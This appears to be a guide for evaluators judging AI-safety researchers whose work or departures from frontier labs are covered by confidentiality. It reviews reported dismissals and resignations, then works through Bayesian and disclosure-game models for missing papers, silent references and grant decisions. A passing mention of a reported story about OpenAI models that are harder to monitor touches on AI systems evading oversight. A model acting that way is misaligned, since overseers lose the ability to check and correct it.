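Confidentiality can obscure both what a researcher did in a job and why it ended. Evaluators ask about departures because the person may have left over poor work, misconduct or a quarrel that could happen again. When the person comes from a frontier lab, the answer is unusually weak evidence. The candidate may be bound by a non-disparagement clause, and the company may refuse to comment, citing the person's privacy or its own security. If they do talk, each has a reputation to protect. The lab would rather people thought it had removed a careless employee than a critic, while the employee would rather be seen as a critic.

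Leaving is also too common to mean much by itself. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2026, Gizmodo compared leading safety at the company to drumming for Spinal Tap, the spoof rock band that keeps losing its drummers.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals but did not name the researchers or the organisation (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). A week later, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni identified themselves as the researchers in their open letter.

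OpenAI has described its reasons in several statements, all of them general:

- The three broke policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as Riley reports, and OpenAI later called those policies "clear".
- Forlini reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations.
- The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan.
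- The mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, OpenAI told NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The table gives the researchers' three separate accounts, taken from their letter and their posts on X. The last column lists records that could help settle each case.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply | Useful records |
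|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; he got no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing | His messages to METR; the policies in force on those dates |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He shared none, removed sensitive details from what he sent, and kept his managers informed | The material he sent; his managers' accounts |
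| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Access logs; her request to IT; the executive's account |

Korbak and colleagues also deny giving The Information its story about OpenAI models that are harder to monitor. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

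Both sides have left out details an outsider would need. OpenAI has not published its investigation or specified which rule each person broke, what information was involved or who received it. The researchers have not published the messages, the shared material or the IT request that might support them, though they may not be allowed to and may no longer have copies. METR could probably say what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR.

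The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about whether it was allowed. Wang accepts that she opened an email she wasn't meant to read. Korbak and Balesni accept that they talked to outsiders, but say this was part of their jobs. OpenAI could therefore have found real breaches by people who were acting in good faith. The accounts conflict most over the rules, which OpenAI calls clear and the researchers say were unfinished. Dated copies of the policies would resolve much of that conflict.

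Even a real breach could be a pretext for removing someone the company finds troublesome. The best test would be whether OpenAI kept other employees who had done the same things, but outsiders don't know whether it did. In a memo OpenAI gave NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations. This is weak evidence against a pretext, since the company gave up very little by agreeing. The timing suggests a pretext, but only weakly, because people who deal with outsiders during a sensitive investigation have more opportunities to mishandle information.

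Politicians were still involved in the dispute at the end of October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman in a letter to protect whistleblowers at the company. The letter puts pressure on OpenAI, but the politicians weren't there and can't confirm what the three did.

### Two dismissals over alleged leaks in 2024

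OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. That June, Aschenbrenner said HR had given him a formal warning for writing a memo about the company's weak protection against espionage and sharing it with the board after a major security incident. By his account, OpenAI later dismissed him for sharing a safety document with outside researchers, although he had first checked it for sensitive information. Balesni's defence is similar. In both cases, the employee decided what was safe to share, and the company may have thought that wasn't the employee's decision.

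Before the dismissal, a lawyer asked Aschenbrenner whether he and his team were loyal to the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The lawyer also asked what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

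If Aschenbrenner recalls the interview questions correctly, they suggest that OpenAI was interested in more than one document. But OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, so the public has only his account. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, inferred from it that the company seemed to treat anything short of blind loyalty as a threat, but one side's account is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Izmailov has said much less in public, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that Aschenbrenner's explanation applies to him.

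Aschenbrenner has since published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays about AI, and started an investment fund. Izmailov went on to work at Anthropic and joined the faculty of New York University. Their later success doesn't show whether the allegations were true. Anthropic's decision to hire Izmailov is some evidence that a company with secrets of its own was willing to trust him, but outsiders don't know what it asked him.

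In January 2026, the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab told its staff that it had terminated its co-founder Barret Zoph, and OpenAI announced that week that it was rehiring him (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI could rely on its own experience of working with Zoph. An evaluator who has never worked with a candidate shouldn't copy another employer's decision without knowing what it was based on.

Aschenbrenner and Izmailov co-wrote a 2023 OpenAI paper on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Their dismissals a few months later did not change the quality of the paper, which anyone can read.

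### Resigning in public, refusing to sign and staying silent

Jan Leike, another author of that paper, co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

Leike's resignation is evidence that he was willing to criticise a powerful employer in public. It also suggests he is discreet, since he gave reasons without revealing technical secrets. His complaint about computing power was specific enough for colleagues to confirm or deny, so an evaluator can use it to check his judgement. The resignation is not evidence about his research ability, and the motives of someone who resigns this way can be mixed. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and a researcher who moves to a competitor may benefit from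 making the old employer look bad.

Public resignations have since become more common. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, some with dramatic farewells. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". A warning that broad shows what worries the writer, but a former colleague can't check it as they could a complaint about computing power.

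Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms. His refusal is stronger evidence of character than a farewell post, because few people would take such a risk for show. It suggests that he cared a great deal about being free to speak, but it doesn't show that his criticisms of OpenAI were right or that he was good at research. It also doesn't count against people who signed, many of whom may have had debts or children and no way to replace the money.

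Most people who leave don't say why, and others tend to guess. According to Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo couldn't say why all the safety staff who left OpenAI around the same time had gone, but he suspected they shared his view that the company was close to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. He may have been right about many of them, but someone who resigned on principle will easily see the same motive in colleagues who just wanted a different job. Assessors can't draw any conclusion about a candidate's character, judgement or research ability from their silence about leaving.

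### An accusation is not proof, and neither is a dismissal

A company that dismisses someone for a leak has usually investigated the case, decided it and written the public statement itself. In California an employer can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so the accusation may never have been tested by anyone outside the company. It is still some evidence, because a lab that dismisses someone loses a skilled employee and risks a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it probably doesn't invent many such accusations from nothing. An evaluator who rejects every accused candidate will turn away some who broke a vague rule and others who broke no rule at all.

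Treating a dismissal as evidence of integrity is just as careless. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) presented the three researchers as whistleblowers in its headline on October 1, before they had told their side. People who leaked for selfish reasons also have a strong incentive to call themselves whistleblowers, and their denials will sound much like those of someone wrongly accused.

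A candidate can also have been wrong to share a document even if the danger it described was real. The candidate's motive matters less to a future employer than whether they would do the same with its secrets. An interviewer could ask every candidate for a sensitive post, "What would you do if you thought we were hiding a serious risk?" A good answer is to raise it internally and take legal advice, then make a legally protected report if that fails. It would be worrying if a safety researcher said they would never tell anyone, or that they would post it publicly.

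### A procedure for judging a departure

Suppose a lab dismissed a researcher in March for sending a draft report to an outside testing organisation. She says her manager had approved it. She is now applying for a grant to do open research and for a job at a nonprofit that tests unreleased models.

1. **Separate research quality from trustworthiness with secrets.** One group of assessors scores her papers, interview and work test without knowing about the dismissal. Someone else examines the departure, so that opinions about the dismissal don't affect the scores.
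2. **Ask for documents she may lawfully share.** These could include a dismissal letter or a court ruling. In Britain an employee with two years' service can require written reasons for a dismissal. In California she may have a decision on unemployment benefit, for which the state considers whether the employer dismissed her for misconduct. She shouldn't send internal emails, even ones that would clear her. Having no documents is not suspicious. Korbak, for example, said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.
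3. **Put the same questions to both sides.** The evaluator should contact the lab only with her consent. Either side may decline to answer.

> (1) Did the employee resign, or did the company end the employment? (2) Did the company allege that the employee broke a rule? If so, which rule was it, and was it in writing at the time? (3) What did the employee do, in general terms and without revealing any confidential information? (4) Who knew about it or approved it beforehand? (5) Could the employee answer the allegation before the decision? (6) How had the company treated others who did the same? (7) What record would support your account?

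4. **Record what remains unresolved.** The lab confirms only her dates of employment, and her manager doesn't reply. The file should read: "Candidate says her manager approved the draft. Lab did not comment. No document seen. Unresolved." A panel member who reads "dismissed for leaking" or "unfairly dismissed" will take the matter as settled.
5. **Choose safeguards suited to the role.** The amount of evidence needed depends on what she could reveal and how much harm that would do.

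| Role | Harm a leak could do | Response to an unresolved allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for open research | Very little, since she will publish the results anyway | Decide on the quality of the research |
| Job with access to a partner's unpublished results | The partner may stop sharing information | Written rules on sharing; a second person approves anything she sends outside for the first six months |
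| Job with access to model weights or dangerous biological findings | Serious harm that nobody can undo | Seek a first-hand account from someone who saw the events; until then, offer work that doesn't need this access |

The grantmaker can fund her without finding out who was right. The nonprofit may reasonably need to know more, and it should apply its sharing rules to all new staff, because someone with a clean record can also misjudge what is safe to send. Her former lab may refuse to let her see its models. If that makes the job impossible, the nonprofit should tell her so and record the reason as lack of access, so that the next evaluator doesn't mistake it for a finding that she leaked.

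## Weighing incomplete evidence and reaching a decision

By this stage, the panel may have a system card that names the candidate, interview scores, three references, a work test and a few entries marked "unresolved". None of these settles whether the candidate is a strong researcher. The panel can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability from new evidence, to combine them and to work out how much a missing paper should count.

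The probabilities, ratios and dollar values used in the calculations below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for frontier-lab researchers, so a panel should use its own estimates.

### How much a missing paper should count

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

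The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the candidate is strong, divided by its probability if the candidate is not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the candidate is strong, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability that the candidate is strong equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.25 give 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

The panel first has to agree on what "strong" means. A grantmaker might define it as "will produce at least one result within a year that other safety researchers use". Without a shared definition, one member's ratio may be about intelligence and another's about reliability, and multiplying the two makes no sense.

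Suppose 20% of applicants are strong, and at an open lab, 60% of strong researchers and 10% of the others have a strong public paper. If an applicant from that lab has no such paper, the odds that they are strong are multiplied by 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, because 40% of strong researchers and 90% of the others lack one. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11, which lowers the chance that the applicant is strong from 20% to 10%.

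Now suppose the lab releases only a quarter of such papers. The shares with a visible paper drop to 15% and 2.5%, so 85% of strong researchers and 97.5% of the others have none. The ratio of these two figures is 0.87, so the chance that a researcher with no visible paper is strong falls only to about 18%.

| Share of strong papers the lab releases (illustrative) | Chance the candidate is strong, given no visible paper |
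|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Three quarters | 13% |
| Half | 16% |
| A quarter | 18% |
| None | 20% |

A visible paper is as strong a sign of ability at the secretive lab as at the open one. At the open lab, 60% of strong researchers and 10% of the others have a visible paper, compared with 15% and 2.5% at the secretive lab. Strong researchers are six times as likely as the others to have one at either lab, so finding one raises the chance that a researcher is strong from 20% to 60%.

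A lack of papers is unlikely to be a good sign, although some candidates suggest that it is one, since labs keep their best work secret. With these inputs, a missing paper would raise the estimate only if the lab released strong papers by its other researchers more than six times as often as strong papers by its strong researchers. A lab might do that on one sensitive topic, but probably not across a whole safety team.

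### What a referee leaves out

The same arithmetic applies to a reference that doesn't mention research ability. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 students a fictional application to study mathematics at university. One referee had taught the applicant maths throughout his advanced school course, and wrote only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. The students then rated the applicant lower than before. The same words made no reliable difference when they came from a tutor who met him once a term. They helped him slightly when the maths teacher had already praised his maths.

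Harris and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. An omission counts against a candidate only if good news would have made the referee more likely to speak. The maths teacher would have known about any talent and wanted to mention it, whereas the tutor probably wouldn't have known about it.

A lab colleague usually knows whether a researcher is strong, but an NDA may keep them from saying so, which makes their silence weaker evidence. Suppose a manager who is free to talk praises the research of 80% of strong staff and 20% of others. Silence from that manager is a quarter as likely for a strong researcher as for a weaker one (0.20/0.80), so it lowers a 20% chance that the candidate is strong to 6%. If a strict NDA cuts the rates of praise to 8% and 2%, the ratio becomes 0.92/0.98 and the chance falls only to 19%.

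### Why silence looks bad when everyone can speak

In the cases so far, evidence has been missing because of the lab or the referee. Candidates also choose what to show, and one with poor results has a reason to hide them. Two economic models from 1981 show the consequences.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, can't lie about it, and can label the box for free. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Sellers therefore do best to reveal everything, and buyers can safely assume the worst when a seller discloses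 nothing.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has several facts about a product and can hide any of them but not falsify them. He ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. In a second version, the buyer has time for only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A panel that asks for "your three best projects" can interpret the answer in the same way, provided the candidate was free to name any project.

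Both arguments depend on claims that the audience can easily check. Grossman contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't verify, partly because "best" is so vague. Many CV lines have the same problem. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He mentions the case in which the buyer can't, but doesn't explore it.

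*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't harm the company's earnings. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) sets out the model that grew from this work. In the model, a person has evidence only some of the time and can't prove having none, so someone with bad news can pass for someone with no news. The audience therefore can't assume the worst from silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that the same model describes people whose cost of speaking is either zero or infinite. This fits lab researchers well, since free candidates can readily show a result while bound candidates have agreements that forbid it.

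People can also hide part of a record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of someone who conceals low returns by claiming a shorter trading record. A researcher could similarly hide two years of failed work by saying that an NDA covers them.

### A simple model of free and bound candidates

Suppose candidates' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A share *p* of them are free to prove their quality, and the rest are bound by confidentiality. The evaluator can't tell whether a silent candidate is free or bound, so all silent candidates get the same estimate, *t*, which is their average quality. A free candidate gains by speaking only if their quality is above *t*, so *t* is also the cut-off between speaking and silence.

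Two groups stay silent. The bound candidates make up a share 1 − *p* of the total and average 1/2. The free candidates below the cut-off make up a share *pt* and average *t*/2. The average of the two groups together is therefore

> t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)². Write *s* for the square root of 1 − *p* and take the square root of both sides. Then t = s(1 − t), and so

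> t = s/(1 + s)

| Share free to speak, *p* (illustrative) | Average of all silent candidates, *t* | Average of those verified as bound | Average of those who are free but silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

As *p* approaches 1, *t* approaches 0, which is the result for boxes of apples. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that silence looks worse when the person is more likely to have been able to speak.

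When 90% of candidates are free to share their work, 316 of every 1,000 stay silent, and 100 of those are bound by confidentiality. An evaluator who doesn't ask about restrictions gives those 100 people an estimate of 0.24, less than half their true average. Asking a few written questions about a candidate's agreements can correct that and is worth the effort. It also gives free candidates a reason to show even ordinary work, because once they know the evaluator can tell them apart from bound candidates, silence would make them look even worse.

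The check puts candidates with the most restrictive contracts at the greatest disadvantage. In the case where half the candidates are bound, suppose four fifths of them can show it and the rest have agreements they aren't allowed to mention. Once the evaluator removes the verified group, the average for the remaining silent candidates falls from 0.41 to 0.29. An evaluator who promised that a blank answer wouldn't count against anyone can keep that promise by treating candidates as bound whenever their lab and leaving date make a secret agreement plausible, as for someone who left OpenAI before May 2024. A few candidates who aren't bound will benefit undeservedly.

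Other candidates could speak if they made the effort to have the lab clear a summary. Suppose half the candidates are in this position, the other half are fully bound, and the effort is equivalent to 0.1 on the quality scale. The cut-off for speaking then rises from 0.41 to 0.52, so some slightly above-average people also keep quiet. Kartik and colleagues find that a second source can make this worse, because a candidate who expects referees to deliver the good news anyway has less reason to seek clearance. The effect reverses when staying silent is the burdensome option, which is an argument for asking every candidate directly for a summary instead of waiting for volunteers.

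Real evaluators probably don't reason as carefully as the model assumes. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, much as the theory predicts. But many recipients weren't suspicious enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. Hiring panels seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a candidate withheld.

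### Is being bound unrelated to quality?

The 0.50 figure for bound candidates depends on restrictions falling equally on good and bad researchers. Peris (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Internal Information Environment of the Firm*, drops the equivalent assumption for companies. In some firms, bad news reaches managers faster than good news. If managers at these firms say nothing, investors have more reason to think good news hasn't arrived yet, and they value the company more highly. In firms where staff hide problems from their bosses, silence should worry investors more.

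Researchers bound by agreements could be stronger or weaker, on average, than those who aren't. Labs may bind their most valued people with longer non-competes or negotiated clauses. They may also attach clauses to severance pay, in which case the people who signed could include more of those the lab wanted to lose. The table below shows how much this matters when half of all candidates are bound. In the second row, a candidate's chance of being bound equals their quality, so someone at 0.9 has a 90% chance of being bound. In the third row, it equals one minus their quality.

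| Who is bound (illustrative) | Average of those verified as bound | Average of all silent candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad alike | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Mostly the better researchers | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Mostly the weaker researchers | 0.33 | 0.32 |

In the third case, verifying the restriction barely helps the candidate, because the restriction itself counts against them. The evaluator should therefore ask how the restriction arose as well as whether it exists. A term in the standard employment contract, like Google DeepMind's in London, covers strong and weak staff alike, so 0.50 is a fair assumption. If the term came with a severance payment, 0.50 may be too generous, although labs also pay severance to good people when they close a team.

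### A worked grant assessment

In a fictional example, a grantmaker receives a request for $180,000 to fund a year of open research on monitoring AI agents. The applicant spent three years on the monitoring team of a frontier lab that publishes about a quarter of its strong papers, and he has no strong published paper. His job required him to sign an NDA, and he has described its scope in writing.

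For each piece of evidence, the panel estimates what share of strong applicants and what share of other applicants would have produced it. It then multiplies the odds that the applicant is strong by the first share divided by the second.

| Evidence (all inputs illustrative) | Strong applicants | Others | Ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | – | – | – | 20% |
| No visible strong paper | 85% | 97.5% | 0.87 | 18% |
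| A system card lists him under monitoring | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 21% |
| Interview score in the top quarter | 40% | 20% | 2 | 34% |
| Three teammates rank him in the top three of ten | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 44% |
| Work test score in the top twentieth | 12% | 4% | 3 | 70% |

Being named on the system card adds little evidence because an ordinary member of the team would probably be named too. The three references share one row because the referees come from the same team, so multiplying by 1.5 for each reference could count a single opinion three times.

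The last row has a similar problem. The interview and the work test both reward people who can spot a flawed experiment, so a candidate who did well in one was likely to do well in the other. The panel therefore needs to compare applicants who had equally good interviews. It estimates that 16% of the strong applicants in this group and 8% of the others would score this high on the test. The ratio drops from 3 to 2, and the final chance that the applicant is strong drops from about 70% to about 61%.

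The validities that Sackett and colleagues published can help keep such ratios realistic. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, and "strong" means the top fifth of applicants, an interview score in the top quarter has a ratio of about 2.3 at the average validity of 0.42. At 0.29, which may be more accurate for people a lab has already selected, the ratio is about 1.8. A work test with the average validity of 0.33 reaches a ratio of 3 only for scores in roughly the top twentieth. A panel member who gives a good interview a ratio of 10 is almost certainly overrating it.

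The starting chance matters more than any single item of evidence. If only 10% of applicants are strong, the same file implies a 41% chance that the applicant is strong, instead of 61%. If 30% are, the chance is 73%. A grantmaker can improve its estimate of the starting chance by checking what share of its earlier grants to similar people met the definition of "strong".

### Fund fully, fund a trial or decline

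Whether a 61% chance justifies funding an applicant depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the funder gains *G* from backing a strong applicant and loses *L* from backing anyone else, funding is worthwhile on average when the chance is above *L*/(*L* + *G*).

Suppose a grantmaker values a year of a strong researcher's work at $300,000 and a year of a weaker researcher's at $60,000. With a $180,000 grant, it gains $120,000 if the applicant is strong and loses $120,000 if not, so it breaks even when the applicant has a 50% chance of being strong. An employer that would lose three times as much from a bad permanent hire as it would gain from a good one needs a 75% chance. A five-month fellowship can be justified at a much lower chance.

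The grantmaker can also start with a trial, paying $45,000 for the first three months and $8,000 for a review of the work, and release the rest of the grant only if the review is favourable. If *c* is the chance that the researcher is strong, the expected gain in thousands of dollars is 240*c* − 120 for the full grant and 159*c* − 65 for the trial. These figures assume that 80% of strong researchers and 30% of others would pass the review, and that the value of the work builds up evenly over the year.

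| Chance the applicant is strong | Expected gain from full grant | Expected gain from trial | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$48,000 | −$17,300 | Decline |
| 50% | $0 | $14,500 | Trial |
| 61% | $26,400 | $32,000 | Trial |
| 80% | $72,000 | $62,200 | Full grant |

With these inputs, the grantmaker should decline below about 41%, fund a trial between 41% and 68%, and fund fully above that. Correcting for the overlap between the interview and the work test changed the decision, because the uncorrected estimate of 70% would have led to a full grant. The options differ little near either boundary, so a panel shouldn't spend long debating whether an applicant is at 66% or 69%.

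If an applicant can't leave a job for only three months of guaranteed funding, the panel might compare the full grant with a review after six months, or with waiting. The panel should also distinguish an applicant who is at 20% because nobody has checked anything from one who is at 20% after a poor work test. It may be worth spending another $800 to test the first applicant before declining.

### The decision record

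The panel should write its reasons down before it tells the applicant the result. Members can fill in their own ratios separately and compare them afterwards, so that the first person to speak doesn't set everyone else's numbers. Together with the table of evidence, a record of one page is enough:

| Entry | What the panel wrote |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "strong" | Will produce at least one result within a year that other safety researchers use |
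| Restrictions | NDA from the standard employment contract, covering unpublished results. Scope described by the applicant; document not requested |
| Estimate | 61%; between 41% and 73% if the starting chance is between 10% and 30% |
| Separate sources | A public document, the interview panel, one lab team, two blind markers |
| Claim not credited | That his tests made the lab adopt its current monitor. No first-hand source |
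| Disagreement | One member put the interview at 1.5, which gives 54% |
| Decision | Three-month trial, then a review by someone who has not worked with him |
| What would change it | A good reference from outside the team, or a first result that others can reproduce |
| Follow-up | Compare the outcome with the definition after twelve months |

The follow-up entry gives the panel feedback it would otherwise lack. If the panel makes 20 grants and gives each about a 60% chance of success, roughly 12 should turn out well. Chance alone could produce anywhere from 8 to 16 successes, so only a large error in the panel's estimates will show up quickly. The panel should also look up what the applicants it declined went on to do, because following up only on grants won't reveal the good researchers it turned away.

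A reader of the record should be able to see whether the panel has counted lab prestige twice. The starting chance of 20% already describes applicants from labs like this one. If a member adds a ratio of 2 because "they only hire the best", the estimate rises from 61% to 76%, and the applicant gets the full grant because of a fact already included in the starting chance. Prestige can also affect the other rows, which is one reason to mark the written work blind.

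Suppose a lab's monitor caught a serious attack, and forty people worked on the monitor. All forty can cite the catch, whether they designed the monitor or only attended the meetings, so the catch has a likelihood ratio of 1 for telling them apart. It may justify a higher starting chance for everyone on the team. To rate one member above the others, the panel needs a claim about what that person contributed, and the record should name the source that supports it.

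Both applicants and panel members can use confidentiality as an excuse. Panel members do so when they write "confidential" beside a reference call that nobody made. For each gap in the evidence, the panel should record whether the applicant could have filled it without breaking an agreement. An NDA explains why an applicant couldn't describe the lab's threshold, but not why he wouldn't discuss an invented monitor or has sent nothing from the two years before he joined the lab. In the simple model, when half the candidates are free to speak, those who are free but stay silent average 0.21, compared with 0.50 for those who can't speak.

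People can also judge secret work more favorably than public work. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports three experiments on US foreign policy in which people gave more weight to information, or rated it more highly, when they believed it was secret. In one of them, participants rated the quality of a National Security Council document higher when it was presented as secret than when it was presented as public. An unpublished safety result from a famous lab may well have the same appeal, and panel members can't find flaws in a paper they haven't seen.

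To guard against this, the panel can set its thresholds before it opens any file and apply them to everyone. Under the inputs above, an applicant from an open lab with one strong paper and no other evidence has a 60% chance of being strong. The monitoring researcher has almost the same chance after an interview, three references and a work test, so both should get a trial. If the panel wants to fund one of them fully, it should be able to point to the row in the table that justifies it.
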